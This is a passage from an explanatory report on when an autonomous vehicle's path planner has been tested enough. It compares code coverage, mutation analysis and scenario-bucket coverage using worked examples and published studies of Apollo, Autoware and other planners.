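# When has an autonomous vehicle's path planner been tested enough? Test adequacy criteria for decisions that cannot be listed

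## What does a path planner decide, and what is a test adequacy criterion?

A path planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that chooses, many times a second, the short-term path the vehicle will follow. Developers test path planners largely in simulation, one traffic situation at a time. They cannot simulate every situation, so at some point they have to stop testing. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a program has been tested enough, or how far the testing still has to go. Researchers have studied such rules since the 1970s, mostly for programs whose behaviour falls into separate cases. A path planner's behaviour varies continuously with the traffic around it, so the older rules are hard to apply to it.

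### One planning cycle

Driving software commonly divides its work among modules. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists these as sensing, perception, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. Perception identifies lanes and objects in the data and works out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where each moving object will go over the next few seconds, and routing picks the roads to the destination, as a satnav does. The path planner takes in all of this and passes a path to the control module, which turns it into steering and braking commands.

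*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system in Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The planner plans at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead, which takes it less than a tenth of a second on average. It then makes a new plan, because the other cars have moved.

Engineers call the vehicle that the software drives the ego vehicle. A path, in this setting, includes its timing: two paths can run along the same line on the road and still differ, because one of them has the vehicle stop halfway. (Many authors say "trajectory" for this.)

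FRENETIX, for example, is an open-source planner from the Technical University of Munich (Trauth, Moller and colleagues, 2024). It starts each cycle by updating the vehicle's position and motion. It then generates candidate paths by drawing a smooth curve from the vehicle's present state to each of a set of end states. Each end state has a distance to the left or right of the route's reference line, a speed and a time of arrival. Ten sideways movements combined with twelve speed profiles would give 120 candidates. The planner discards every candidate that requires more acceleration or a tighter turn than the vehicle can manage, then scores the rest and chooses the one with the lowest score. For 800 candidates, the computation takes about 8 milliseconds.

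The formula that produces the score is the cost function. In FRENETIX it is a weighted sum:

J(path) = w₁ · J₁(path) + w₂ · J₂(path) + … + wₙ · Jₙ(path)

Each J on the right measures one aspect of the path, such as discomfort or the probability of a collision, and each w is a weight, a number that sets how much that aspect counts. The terms can have different shapes. In Apollo, the term for an obstacle is zero while the obstacle is far away, grows as the gap narrows, and jumps to a very large value once the gap is too small. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) studies an industrial partner's planner, which has six weights. One multiplies the largest lateral (sideways) acceleration along the path. The other five are fixed penalties that the planner adds when a path crosses a threshold, such as the speed limit.

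Designers choose the weights, because physics does not determine them. They use judgement, or try many settings and keep those that produce good driving. When one path is better in one aspect and a second path is better in another, the weights determine which path the planner selects.

Other planners are neural networks trained on records of human driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this approach in detail. Many of these planners contain no cost function that a tester could read.

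Hand-written planners are still used and still competitive. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced only the planner in UniAD, a driving system made of neural networks, with each of sixteen textbook designs. In a photorealistic simulator, nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. Version 2.0 of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, offers both hand-written and learned planners, and its *Planning component design* lists the rule-based planner as the default.

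### A parked car and an oncoming one

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving along a two-lane street. A parked car blocks its lane, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three candidate paths have passed the physical check.

On path A, the ego vehicle passes the parked car immediately with a sharp swerve. On path B, it also passes immediately, but in a gentler curve that keeps it in the opposite lane for longer. On path C, it stops behind the parked car and waits. The cost function has a term for lateral acceleration, with a weight of 0.4, and several other terms, which the table shows as a single sum, "other costs".

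| Candidate path | Other costs | Lateral acceleration | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass at once, sharp swerve | 2 | 3 | 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 |
| B: pass at once, gentle curve | 4 | 1 | 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 |
| C: wait behind the parked car | 7 | 0 | 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 7 |

Path A has the lowest of the three totals, 3.2, so the planner chooses it. In this report, a decision is the choice of one candidate path in one planning cycle. The planner does not record a reason for its decision, and its program contains no rule such as "swerve if the oncoming car is still far enough away."

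The decision also lasts only one cycle. In the next cycle the oncoming car is nearer, the planner generates new candidates with new costs, and waiting may now have the lowest cost. At ten cycles a second, a twenty-second drive contains 200 decisions, and the ego vehicle's route consists of the first piece of each of the 200 chosen paths.

Real planners must choose position and speed together, which makes the outcome harder to predict than it looks in the table. Fan and colleagues work through a case in which the ego vehicle and an oncoming car both travel at 10 metres per second. They would meet 40 metres ahead, so the planner first plans to move aside there. It then slows the ego vehicle to 5 metres per second for the encounter. At the lower speed, the ego vehicle would meet the oncoming car after only 30 metres, so the planner moves the manoeuvre to that point and recomputes the speed.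 The planner does all of this before the ego vehicle begins to turn.

### Scenarios, simulators and oracles

A test case for a path planner is a scenario, which Laurent and colleagues define as a map, the ego vehicle's starting state and destination, the fixed and moving objects around the vehicle, and a time limit. A test suite is a set of scenarios. Three of the ten scenarios in their suite closely resemble the running example. In one, the ego vehicle overtakes a parked car on an empty road. In another, it has time to overtake before an oncoming car arrives. In the third, it has to let the oncoming car pass first.

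People also use the word "scenario" for much looser descriptions than this. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels of abstraction. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, such as "the ego vehicle passes a parked car while another car approaches". An abstract scenario states the same thing formally. A logical scenario adds parameters, such as a parked car between 20 and 60 metres ahead. Only a concrete scenario, which fixes every value, can run as a test.

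Testers run the planner in a simulator, a program that computes the path the ego vehicle would drive in a given scenario. The simulator records the vehicle's location, direction, speed and acceleration at many moments along that path. Simulation has limits. In the simulator that Laurent and colleagues used, the other cars follow courses that depend only on their starting conditions, so an oncoming driver never brakes to let the ego vehicle through. But testing on real roads can't replace simulation, because dangerous situations are too rare there. Laurent and colleagues cite a calculation by Wachenfeld and Winner, based on German highway data, that a test fleet would need to drive 6.61 billion kilometres to encounter some of the fatal ones.

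Once the simulator has produced a path, the tester needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a test result is acceptable. For a program that sorts names, the oracle is simply whether the names come out in alphabetical order. Laurent and colleagues reject "no crash" as the oracle for a planner for two reasons. First, a vehicle can drive badly without crashing. If the ego vehicle takes path A and clears the oncoming car by a hand's breadth, the test passes, although any passenger would call it a failure. Second, a vehicle can crash even after making the best available decision, for example when it is waiting behind the parked car and the oncoming driver veers into it.

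Look's experiments support this. His simulator places other cars on the road, and some of them steer straight at the ego vehicle. The best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's planner against those cars, although it did far better against standing and oncoming cars. A crash count alone also gives little information about which component is at fault. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception data, so a safe path existed and UniAD's planner was to blame. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of the other 151 crashes. The perception may have missed the other car, there may have been no way out, or both planners may have chosen badly.

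Even whether a collision occurred can depend on how it is measured. Look compared a textbook planner with UniAD's planner on recorded drives, using two published collision tests. The textbook planner collided less often than UniAD's under the stricter test (0.14% against 0.53%), but more often under the coarser test, which draws the vehicle's outline less exactly (0.75% against 0.28%). Most of the textbook planner's collisions under the coarser test came from two scenes in which the ego vehicle was standing still.

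Testers therefore often compute measurements instead of giving a verdict. Laurent and colleagues use the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other object to measure safety, and the largest acceleration along the path to measure comfort. A tester can use these measurements to compare two paths through the same scenario, but a person still has to decide which values are acceptable.

### When is a test suite adequate?

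A test adequacy criterion is a standard for deciding whether a test suite is thorough enough. It is independent of the oracle, which is used to decide whether the planner passed a given test, so a planner can fail half the tests in a thorough suite.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of two decades of research, gives the two standard definitions of a test adequacy criterion. In the first, a criterion is a stopping rule, a function C that takes a program p, its specification s and a test suite t and returns true or false. If C(p, s, t) is true, the suite is adequate and testing may stop. In the second, the function returns a number between 0 and 1, the degree of adequacy, which people usually quote as a percentage. When the criterion names a list of items to exercise, this percentage is the coverage, so a suite that exercises 45 of 60 items has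 75% coverage. Setting a threshold, such as 90%, turns the degree of adequacy into a stopping rule.

In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart asked for criteria so strong that any program that passed an adequate suite would have to be free of errors. Under such a criterion, all adequate suites must give the same verdict on the program, and each error must have at least one adequate suite that reveals it. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion has both properties, and they turned to approximations. Zhu and colleagues admit that the exact relation between satisfying a criterion and having correct software remains unclear. They add that in practice testing commonly stops when the money or time runs out.

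A modest criterion can still be useful. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) recommends using coverage mainly to find items that no test has exercised, since each one suggests a test to write.

### The classical criteria

Most of the older criteria refer to the program's code. A small invented rule from a planner will serve to compare them:

`if speed > limit or gap < 1: cost = cost + 100`

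**Statement coverage** is the share of the program's statements that run during at least one test. A single scenario in which a candidate path breaks the speed limit runs every statement in the rule, giving it 100% statement coverage.

**Branch coverage** counts the outcomes of each choice in the program. Here the suite also needs a case in which the condition is false and the planner adds no penalty. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but the reverse is not true, as the single speeding scenario shows.

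Two tests, one above the speed limit and one below it, both with a wide gap, achieve full branch coverage. But the comparison `gap < 1` doesn't affect the result in either test, so both would still pass if the programmer had typed 0.1 by mistake. **Modified condition/decision coverage** (MC/DC) addresses this by requiring tests to show that each elementary condition can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. This rule needs three tests: fast with a wide gap, slow with a narrow gap, and slow with a wide gap. In general, N conditions need N + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination can take up to 2^N. *Structural Testing* gives an example with five conditions in which MC/DC needs 6 tests and testing every combination needs 13. Aviation standards require MC/DC and a justification for each element the tests leave uncovered, because some code may be unreachable.

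A planner can still contain a fault after its tests reach full coverage under any of these criteria. For example, the slow test with a narrow gap exposes the mistyped 0.1 if the gap is half a metre, but misses it if the gap is five centimetres.

In **equivalence partitioning**, the tester divides the inputs into classes within which the program should behave in the same way, and takes one or a few tests from each class. Speeds below the limit might form one class and speeds above it another. The tester assumes that if the program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles them all correctly. The quality of the division therefore depends on how well the tester knows which inputs are alike.

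**Mutation analysis** measures a test suite by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, such as `gap > 1` for `gap < 1` or a penalty of 0 for 100. Each copy is a mutant. The tool runs the test suite on the original and on the mutants, and if a mutant's output differs from the original's in at least one test, the suite has killed that mutant. Some changes make no difference to the output on any input, and the tester has to leave these equivalent mutants out of the count. With M mutants, E of them equivalent and D killed, the mutation score is

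S = D / (M − E)

If 2 of 50 mutants are equivalent and a suite kills 42 of the rest, it scores 42/48, or 87.5%. Each surviving mutant that is not equivalent is a change to the program that no test in the suite detects.

The usual defence of using small artificial faults to represent real ones, which Zhu and colleagues set out and call very strong, makes two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so real faults resemble small changes. The second is that tests that catch simple faults usually catch complicated ones as well. The method also takes a lot of work. The number of mutants grows roughly with the square of the program's length, and people have to inspect the survivors because no general procedure can tell whether a surviving mutant is equivalent to the original program. In one set of experiments, 8.8% of the mutants were equivalent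 on average.

A path planner also contains numbers that can be mutated, and Laurent and colleagues build a criterion called weight coverage on changes to the weights of the cost function. A mutant of a sorting program is killed if its list differs at all from the original's, but the paths of a planner and its mutant may lie only a millimetre apart. The tester therefore needs a rule, called the mutation oracle, for deciding whether such a difference counts.

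## Why can the planner's decisions not be listed, and why does code coverage not help?

The most direct adequacy criterion for a path planner would be that tests have produced every decision it can make. Applying it would require a list of those decisions, which nobody can write because paths vary continuously, nobody knows in advance which scenarios lead to which decision, and the planner may choose two nearly identical paths for different reasons. Code coverage doesn't solve this problem, even though a program has a finite number of lines, because a planner runs almost the same lines whichever path it chooses.

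### Three obstacles to a list

Laurent and colleagues define a path as a sequence of points, each with a time, a location, a direction, a speed and an acceleration. At ten points a second, a ten-second path has 100 points. Apart from its time, each point needs five numbers, two of them for the location, so the path needs 500. The laws of motion restrict how many of these numbers can combine, but infinitely many paths are still possible.

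A tester could get around that by rounding, treating all paths within ten centimetres of each other as one, but would still have to find a scenario that produces each path on the list. Bartocci and colleagues describe FRENETIX as deterministic, for example, so the same scenario should give the same path every time, but it is hard to work backwards from a path to a scenario. In the example of the parked car, path A (the sharp swerve) has a cost of 3.2 and path B (the gentle curve) has a cost of 4.4. For the planner to choose B, the cost of A has to rise by more than 1.2 relative to the cost of B. The tester can't work out from these numbers what to change in the street. Moving the oncoming car closer raises the cost of both paths, and perhaps that of B more, because B keeps the ego vehicle in the opposite lane for longer. The tester also controls only the start of the scenario, and by the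 time the ego vehicle reaches the parked car, dozens of earlier decisions have shaped its speed and position.

Even a complete list of paths would not list every decision that needs testing, because the planner can choose the same path for different reasons. Suppose an oncoming car adds 10 to the cost of both passing paths. Their totals become 13.2 and 14.4, so path C wins with a cost of 7, and the ego vehicle waits. If the street instead has no oncoming car but a solid line down the middle, and the cost function adds 10 to any path that crosses the line, the totals are the same and the ego vehicle waits in the same place. A list of paths would have one entry for both scenes. But if a programmer had forgotten the term for oncoming cars, only the scene with the oncoming car would expose the mistake.

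Laurent and colleagues conclude that testers can't directly check whether a test suite covers all of the planner's decisions, and so need a proxy. Their proxy is weight coverage, which a later section explains.

### Does a finite grid of candidates help?

FRENETIX and similar planners compare only a finite set of candidates in each cycle, so a tester could at least number them. The standard planner in *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on self-play training, has 150 candidates.

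A drive, however, consists of many decisions in a row. Take a planner with 100 candidates that runs ten cycles a second. In ten seconds it makes 100 decisions, each with 100 possible outcomes, so the number of possible sequences is

100 × 100 × … × 100 = 100^100 = 10^200

This is an upper limit. Most of these sequences are absurd, because a car can't swerve left and right ten times a second, and the choice in one cycle constrains the choices in the next. But even if only two candidates were serious options in each cycle, there would be 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. A computer that simulated a billion drives a second would need about 40 trillion years to run them all.

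The tester could require only that each of the 100 grid positions be selected at least once, without covering sequences. This list is short, but its entries have no fixed meaning because the grid moves with the vehicle. Trauth and colleagues explain that in FRENETIX the range of end speeds depends on the vehicle's current state and acceleration limits. Candidate 37 might therefore end at walking pace in one cycle and at 50 kilometres an hour in another. The list would also count waiting because of the solid line and waiting because of the oncoming car as the same item.

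Apollo's planner first finds a rough path through a grid of sampled points, and an optimiser then smooths it into a curve that can pass between the points. Fan and colleagues considered describing the vehicle's behaviour with a fixed set of states, but they argue that such a set can hardly be accurate when there are dozens of obstacles. They use the rough path as the description instead.

### Why code coverage fills up early

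The core of a planner that compares candidates fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
best_path = none
lowest_cost = infinity
for each path in candidate_paths:
    if the vehicle cannot drive path:
        skip to the next path
    cost = 0
    for each aspect i:
        cost = cost + w[i] * J[i](path)
    if cost < lowest_cost:
        best_path = path
        lowest_cost = cost
return best_path
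```

Suppose this program runs for one cycle in the street with the parked car, with one extra candidate, D, that requires an impossibly tight turn. The program checks path A first and stores it because its cost of 3.2 is below infinity. Path B's cost of 4.4 is not below 3.2, so the program keeps path A. It also keeps path A after checking path C, and it skips path D. In that one cycle, a tenth of a second of driving, every line has run and each `if` condition has been both true and false. Statement coverage and branch coverage are therefore 100%, and so is MC/DC, because each `if` contains only one condition.

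If the oncoming car is nearer and the planner picks path C instead, the program runs the same lines. The choice between swerving and waiting depends on the numbers in `cost`, which code coverage doesn't record.

The functions that compute each aspect J contain branches of their own, such as a check for speeding. Covering these branches doesn't require a more varied set of tests, because the planner evaluates every candidate, and even the ones it rejects count towards coverage. The standard planner in *SPACeR* has a speed range of 0 to 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If its candidates span that range on a street with a 50 km/h limit, some break the limit and some don't, so a speed check takes both branches in the first cycle, even if the ego vehicle never speeds. Similarly, a single parked car can exercise all three cases of Apollo's obstacle term (far away, near and too close) if some candidates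 pass wide of the car, some pass near it and some go through it.

A stricter criterion could require tests for every possible route through the code, meaning every combination of branch outcomes. This would distinguish cases in which different candidates win. But with 100 drivable candidates, the comparison `cost < lowest_cost` is always true for the first and can be true or false for each of the other 99. A single cycle therefore has 2^99 possible routes, too many to test.

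Laurent and Arcaini (2021) argue in *Shake Those System Parameters!* that simple tests showing only one type of decision can satisfy the structural criteria for any system that makes decisions by combining several considerations in a formula. They presented the argument in the new-ideas track of the software engineering conference ASE. They compared those criteria with an alternative on a path planner, so the direct evidence comes from one system. The longer article that followed, *Parameter coverage for testing of autonomous driving systems under uncertainty*, repeats the point for driving systems in general.

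Measurements on Autoware also suggest that code coverage is a poor guide to how much driving behaviour has been tested. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuzzer, a program that generates tests by randomly changing earlier ones and keeping the most promising. Many fuzzers keep the tests that reach new code, but DriveFuzz scores how badly the ego vehicle drives, counting hard braking, sharp turns, skids and near misses. During a six-hour test of Autoware, code coverage quickly levelled off at about 32%, but after that the ego vehicle still drove through new parts of the map, behaved in varied ways, had collisions and broke speed limits.

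Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that driving software consists of many small programs that run in loops and send each other data, and the data determine the behaviour far more than the choice of branch does. The 32% figure is less alarming than it looks because it refers to all of Autoware, and the code that never ran included graphical displays and alternative controllers that were not in use.

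### Ninety-one junctions and eight

A study of Apollo 7.0 shows that where the vehicle drives can have little effect on how many lines of code are covered. In *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) wanted smaller maps for testing. They started from a map of San Francisco with 91 junctions and described each junction by the number of roads meeting there, the angles between them, the type of traffic control and whether there is a pedestrian crossing. The junctions have three or four roads, traffic lights or stop signs, and crossings or none. That makes eight combinations, so the program built maps with one junction for each and picked the angles at random from the range found in the city.

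The researchers then sent Apollo along routes through the original map and three generated ones, and counted how many lines of the planning component's code ran.

| Map | Junctions | Lines covered |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 91 | 8,275 |
| Generated map 1 | 8 | 8,232 |
| Generated map 2 | 8 | 8,205 |
| Generated map 3 | 8 | 8,238 |

Each small map reached more than 99% of the San Francisco figure. The lines that only the San Francisco map covered handled mistakes in the map file, such as crossings with missing identifiers, and were unrelated to the city's streets. Error handling also accounted for most of the small differences among the generated maps.

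Tang and colleagues treat this as a success, since eight junctions give the same diversity as 91 with less testing. That is true if diversity means the lines of code that run, or the planner's switches between stages of a manoeuvre, which they also recorded and which were the same on all four maps. But the line counts can't show whether the other 83 junctions are redundant or differ in ways that change the chosen path without changing the lines that run, as a slightly sharper bend would.

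A fourth generated map points towards the second explanation. It added junctions with no lights or signs, where a human driver has to watch for other traffic and decide who goes first. The map had 12 junctions, and coverage was 8,236 lines, about the same as before. Apollo drove through the uncontrolled junctions as if they were ordinary road.

### Generating tests from the planner's own structure

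Tests can also be derived from the code. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) read the code of Apollo 7.0's planner to identify the situations it distinguishes, then built a fuzzer based on those situations. They are a different team from the makers of DriveFuzz.

Apollo's planner has three layers. The top layer has 14 scenes, such as following a lane, turning right at traffic lights or making an emergency stop. In every cycle, the planner selects the scene that fits the vehicle's state, the road and the signals. Each scene consists of stages. The right turn has a stop stage at the line, a creep stage in which the vehicle edges into the intersection, and a cruise stage in which it drives through. Each stage runs a series of tasks, which compute the path. Many stages share the same tasks.

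The code allows 80 transitions between scenes, counting those in which the planner stays in the same scene. The researchers could test 30 of them. Most of the others involved scenes such as parking or yield signs, for which the simulator's map lacked the necessary markings, and some would have required changes to Apollo's settings.

They combined these transitions with the behaviour of one other vehicle travelling in the same direction. It could start in any of eight positions around the ego vehicle and make any of nine manoeuvres, such as cutting in while braking. They discarded combinations of position and manoeuvre that posed no threat, for instance because the two vehicles moved apart, and kept 32. This gave them 712 starting scenarios, including some added because they raised code coverage. The fuzzer then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. It favoured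 scenarios according to a score based on how close the vehicles came, how far the ego vehicle strayed from the centre of its lane and how far it pointed away from the lane's direction.

In 20,635 tests, the tool recorded 520 hazardous behaviours. A behaviour counted as hazardous if the ego vehicle hit something, stood still for too long or failed its mission, for example by not stopping after an emergency command. Kim and colleagues traced the 520 cases to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown, and sorted the causes by kind of error.

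| Kind of error | Root causes | Hazardous behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path optimisation | 6 | 206 | Brakes too gently and hits a stopped vehicle |
| Missing functionality | 4 | 74 | Waits indefinitely behind a vehicle that has stopped near an intersection |
| Settings | 2 | 88 | Keeps changing the place where it is going to pull over |
| Settings combined with another kind | 2 | 98 | Never moves off again after a stop sign |
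| Design | 1 | 54 | Fails to carry out an emergency stop |

The failure at the stop sign results from the structure of the code. Apollo stops the vehicle by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign scene can remove a stop sign's wall. In the failing tests, the vehicle could not complete a lane change, so Apollo calculated a new route and selected the scene again. By then the front of the vehicle had crossed the stop line, so the planner selected the lane-following scene. That scene can't remove the wall, and the vehicle stayed where it was.

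Another fault was in the check Apollo makes before a lane change. The centres of the two lanes must be no further apart than half the lanes' combined width plus a margin of 0.3 metres. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, eight centimetres over the limit, so the planner ruled out the lane change and stopped, without reporting that it could not follow the instruction. The researchers patched four faults, including this one and the one at the stop sign. The failures disappeared, with no apparent side effects.

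In the collision with the stopped vehicle, Apollo detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 metres away and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at full braking. The path optimiser, which also accounts for ride comfort, prevented full braking. Running the optimiser's code in a test is not enough to expose this fault, because the test must also create a situation where comfort and safety conflict. Code coverage is even less help with missing functionality, because it only measures how much of the existing code the tests run.

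Kim and colleagues also measured how much of the planner's code their tests ran. The tests reached 83.63% of the functions and achieved 63.22% decision coverage, where a "decision" is a branching point in the code, not the choice of a path. Both percentages include only the code for choosing scenes and for carrying out scenes, stages and path-generating tasks. The researchers left out unreachable code, code that runs only under different settings, and situations outside the scope of their tests.

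The branches that stayed uncovered mostly handled start-up failures and system errors, which ordinary driving doesn't cause. The creep stage of the right turn also never ran. Apollo skips it if the vehicle is moving faster than a certain speed after the stop, and with the configured vehicle parameters, the vehicle always exceeded that speed.

The researchers conclude from this that the gaps in coverage did not come from a lack of variety in their scenarios. They may be right, but that doesn't show that the scenarios were varied enough. Each test contained one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction as the ego vehicle. The street with a parked car and an oncoming one could not have occurred in any of the 20,635 tests, and this can't be seen from either percentage.

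Using the structure of the code to generate tests did help find faults. In a separate comparison, SafePlanner and three simplified versions each ran for nine hours. Random testing found 4 distinct faults, 40% of SafePlanner's total, and nothing new after the third hour. Adding either the structured scenarios or the guided search alone raised the share to about 70%.

### What testers can learn from code that never ran

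Tests can't reveal a fault in a function they never run, so low coverage is a warning. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the unit tests that come with Autoware. A unit test calls a single function directly, without simulating a drive. Only 8 of the 21 packages in the planning module had unit tests, and in those 8 the tests ran 210 of 1,313 functions (16%). One of the functions they missed computes the speed along a path.

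The rest of the planner may still have run, since simulated drives exercise much of the same code. The figures still give developers a list of functions to look at. Wang and colleagues found that the untested code included whole files, helper functions, error-handling code and branches whose conditions never came true.

In two studies of Apollo, measuring coverage of whole manoeuvres revealed what the tests had missed and how to change them. In the runs by Tang and colleagues, the planner never entered its right-turn scene, because the simulated traffic lights were always green and Apollo uses that scene only for turning right on red. The remedy is to add a red light. Kim and colleagues did test the right-turn scene, but their coverage record showed that the creep stage inside it never ran in any of their 20,635 tests. To test that stage, someone would have to change the vehicle's parameters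 so that it pulled away more slowly.

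## Why does covering traffic scenarios leave decisions untested?

Scenario coverage counts the traffic situations in which the planner has driven, rather than the lines of code it has executed. It would have revealed that SafePlanner's tests contained no oncoming cars. But the list is divided by traffic situation, and the planner may change its decision within a single entry. One test then marks the entry as covered, even if it exercised only one of the two decisions. Several other entries can share the same decision, so testing each of them repeats it.

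### Scenario classes

Coverage can be expressed as a percentage only if the scenarios form a finite list. One way to get such a list is to describe traffic by features that are either present or absent. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a T-junction with three variables: whether the ego vehicle turns left or drives straight on, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which the paper calls scenario classes. A single recorded drive belongs to one class, so it covers 1/8 of them, or 12.5%. With n independent features there are 2^n classes, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty.

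Features depend on each other, since a vehicle can't change lanes on a single-lane road. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange them in a tree, with "lane change" under multi-lane roads. Suppose the road is either a junction with two optional features, a single-lane road with one, or a multi-lane road with four. The tree then has 2² + 2¹ + 2⁴ = 22 classes. Combining the three road types freely with all seven features would give 3 × 2⁷ = 384 classes, most of them meaningless.

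A program sorts recordings into classes by fixed rules. In this study, a vehicle counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. A pedestrian counts as crossing when in the vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian who steps out nine metres ahead and one who steps out two metres ahead therefore fall into the same class, although the planner may have to respond quite differently.

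### Buckets and their combinations

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so testers divide their ranges into intervals called buckets. ASAM, a car-industry standards association, maintains OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing scenarios. The *Coverage* chapter of the language's documentation uses the tested vehicle's speed at the start of a lane change as an example, dividing the range from 10 to 130 km/h into twelve buckets of 10 km/h each. A bucket counts as covered once a value in it has occurred, but testers can set a higher target, such as five cut-ins from the left and five from the right.

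Twelve tests are enough to cover the twelve speed buckets. But a planner's decision depends on several quantities at once, and ASAM's language lets testers cross them, for example the ego vehicle's speed, the distance to another car and that car's relative speed. Crossing k quantities with b buckets each gives b^k cells to cover, one for each combination of buckets.

| Quantities, 12 buckets each | Cells | Simulation time at one minute per cell |
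|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 144 | 2.4 hours |
| 3 | 1,728 | 29 hours |
| 4 | 20,736 | 14 days |
| 6 | 2,985,984 | 5.7 years |

Testers avoid this growth by covering only small combinations. Pairwise coverage requires any two buckets of different quantities to occur together in at least one test. One test covers many pairs, so the suites stay small. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Fuchs et al.) describes the traffic around a cruise control with 31 parameters, each split into three ranges. Combining all the ranges would give 3^31 cells, about 618 trillion, but the paper's algorithm covered every pair with 80 scenarios.

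Most coverage arguments consider one factor at a time, or at most two or three together, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026). A test suite that satisfies such a criterion may never trigger a fault that requires four particular conditions at once, such as a parked lorry, an oncoming car, a bend and a wet road.

### The decision changes at 50 metres

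Suppose that passing the parked car takes four seconds and the oncoming car drives at 10 metres per second, so it covers 40 metres in that time. The planner also requires a margin of 10 metres, so it passes if the gap is more than 50 metres and waits if the gap is less. The gap is the distance from the oncoming car to the point where the ego vehicle returns to its lane, measured when the ego vehicle is about to pull out. For simplicity, all paths that pass count as one decision.

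A tester divides the gap sizes into four ranges and runs one test in each. The table's last column shows a faulty planner that passes at any gap above 40 metres because its programmer forgot the margin.

| Gap bucket | Gap in the test | Correct planner | Planner without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 m | 30 m | waits | waits |
| 40–60 m | 55 m | passes | passes |
| 60–80 m | 70 m | passes | passes |
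| 80–100 m | 90 m | passes | passes |

The suite has 100% coverage, and the two planners behave identically in all four tests. But at a gap of 45 metres, the faulty planner would pull out and return to its lane with the oncoming car only five metres away. The 40–60 metre bucket contains both decisions, but it counts as covered after the test at 55 metres, which exercises only one of them. The two buckets above 60 metres contain the same decision, so the test at 90 metres repeats the decision already tested at 70.

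A tester who knew about the change at 50 metres could put a bucket boundary there. But the point of change moves with the traffic. If the oncoming car drives at v metres per second, the planner needs a gap of 4v + 10 metres, which is 30 metres at a speed of 5 and 70 metres at a speed of 15. Crossing three speed buckets with the four gap buckets gives twelve cells:

| Speed of the oncoming car | Gap 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | 80–100 m |
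|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m/s | both | both | passes | passes |
| 10–15 m/s | waits | both | both | passes |
| 15–20 m/s | waits | waits | both | both |

Half of the cells contain both decisions. If the tester halves the width of every bucket, the grid has 48 cells. Six still contain both decisions, and the other 42 contain only one each. Narrower buckets thus reduce the share of cells that hide a change of decision from 50% to 12.5%, but more tests repeat what another test has already shown.

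The point of change also depends on the planner. In a planner with a cost function, 50 metres is the gap at which the cost of passing falls below the cost of waiting, and the number appears nowhere in the code. If the developers adjust a weight, the change may move to 57 metres, and buckets chosen for the old version no longer fit.

### Two suites with the same coverage

Birkemeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of a value within a bucket matters. They made 50 faulty versions of an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the vehicle ahead, and counted how many each test suite detected.

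The researchers compared two kinds of test suite, each with 80 scenarios that covered every pair of ranges. In one, an expert chose a single value to represent each range in every scenario. In the other, the program drew a new random value from the range for each scenario, and the researchers repeated the draw ten times. Counting the ranges and pairs covered can't distinguish these suites, but the ones with random values found more faults, and the difference was large and statistically significant (p < 0.005).

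Smaller suites of seven scenarios, which covered each range but not each pair, had a medium-sized advantage that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In a third variant, the program drew values from a parameter's whole span instead of from the three ranges. Thirty such scenarios found about as many faults as the 80 with the expert's values.

Birkemeyer and colleagues explain that no single value can represent a range in every scenario. A speed that is typical of its range on a straight road may be a special case in a sharp bend. They report that values from the same range did not always lead to the same behaviour, although equivalence partitioning assumes they do. Their evidence comes from one cruise control system, which doesn't steer.

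### The same drives score 100% and 26%

The choice of features has a similar effect on the score. Schallau and colleagues ran 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians on a randomly chosen map. They analysed each simulation with every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. Cutting the drives at junctions gave them 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. They measured the coverage of these segments with the full tree of features and with parts of it.

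| Features that define the classes | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs combined with other road users | 48% |
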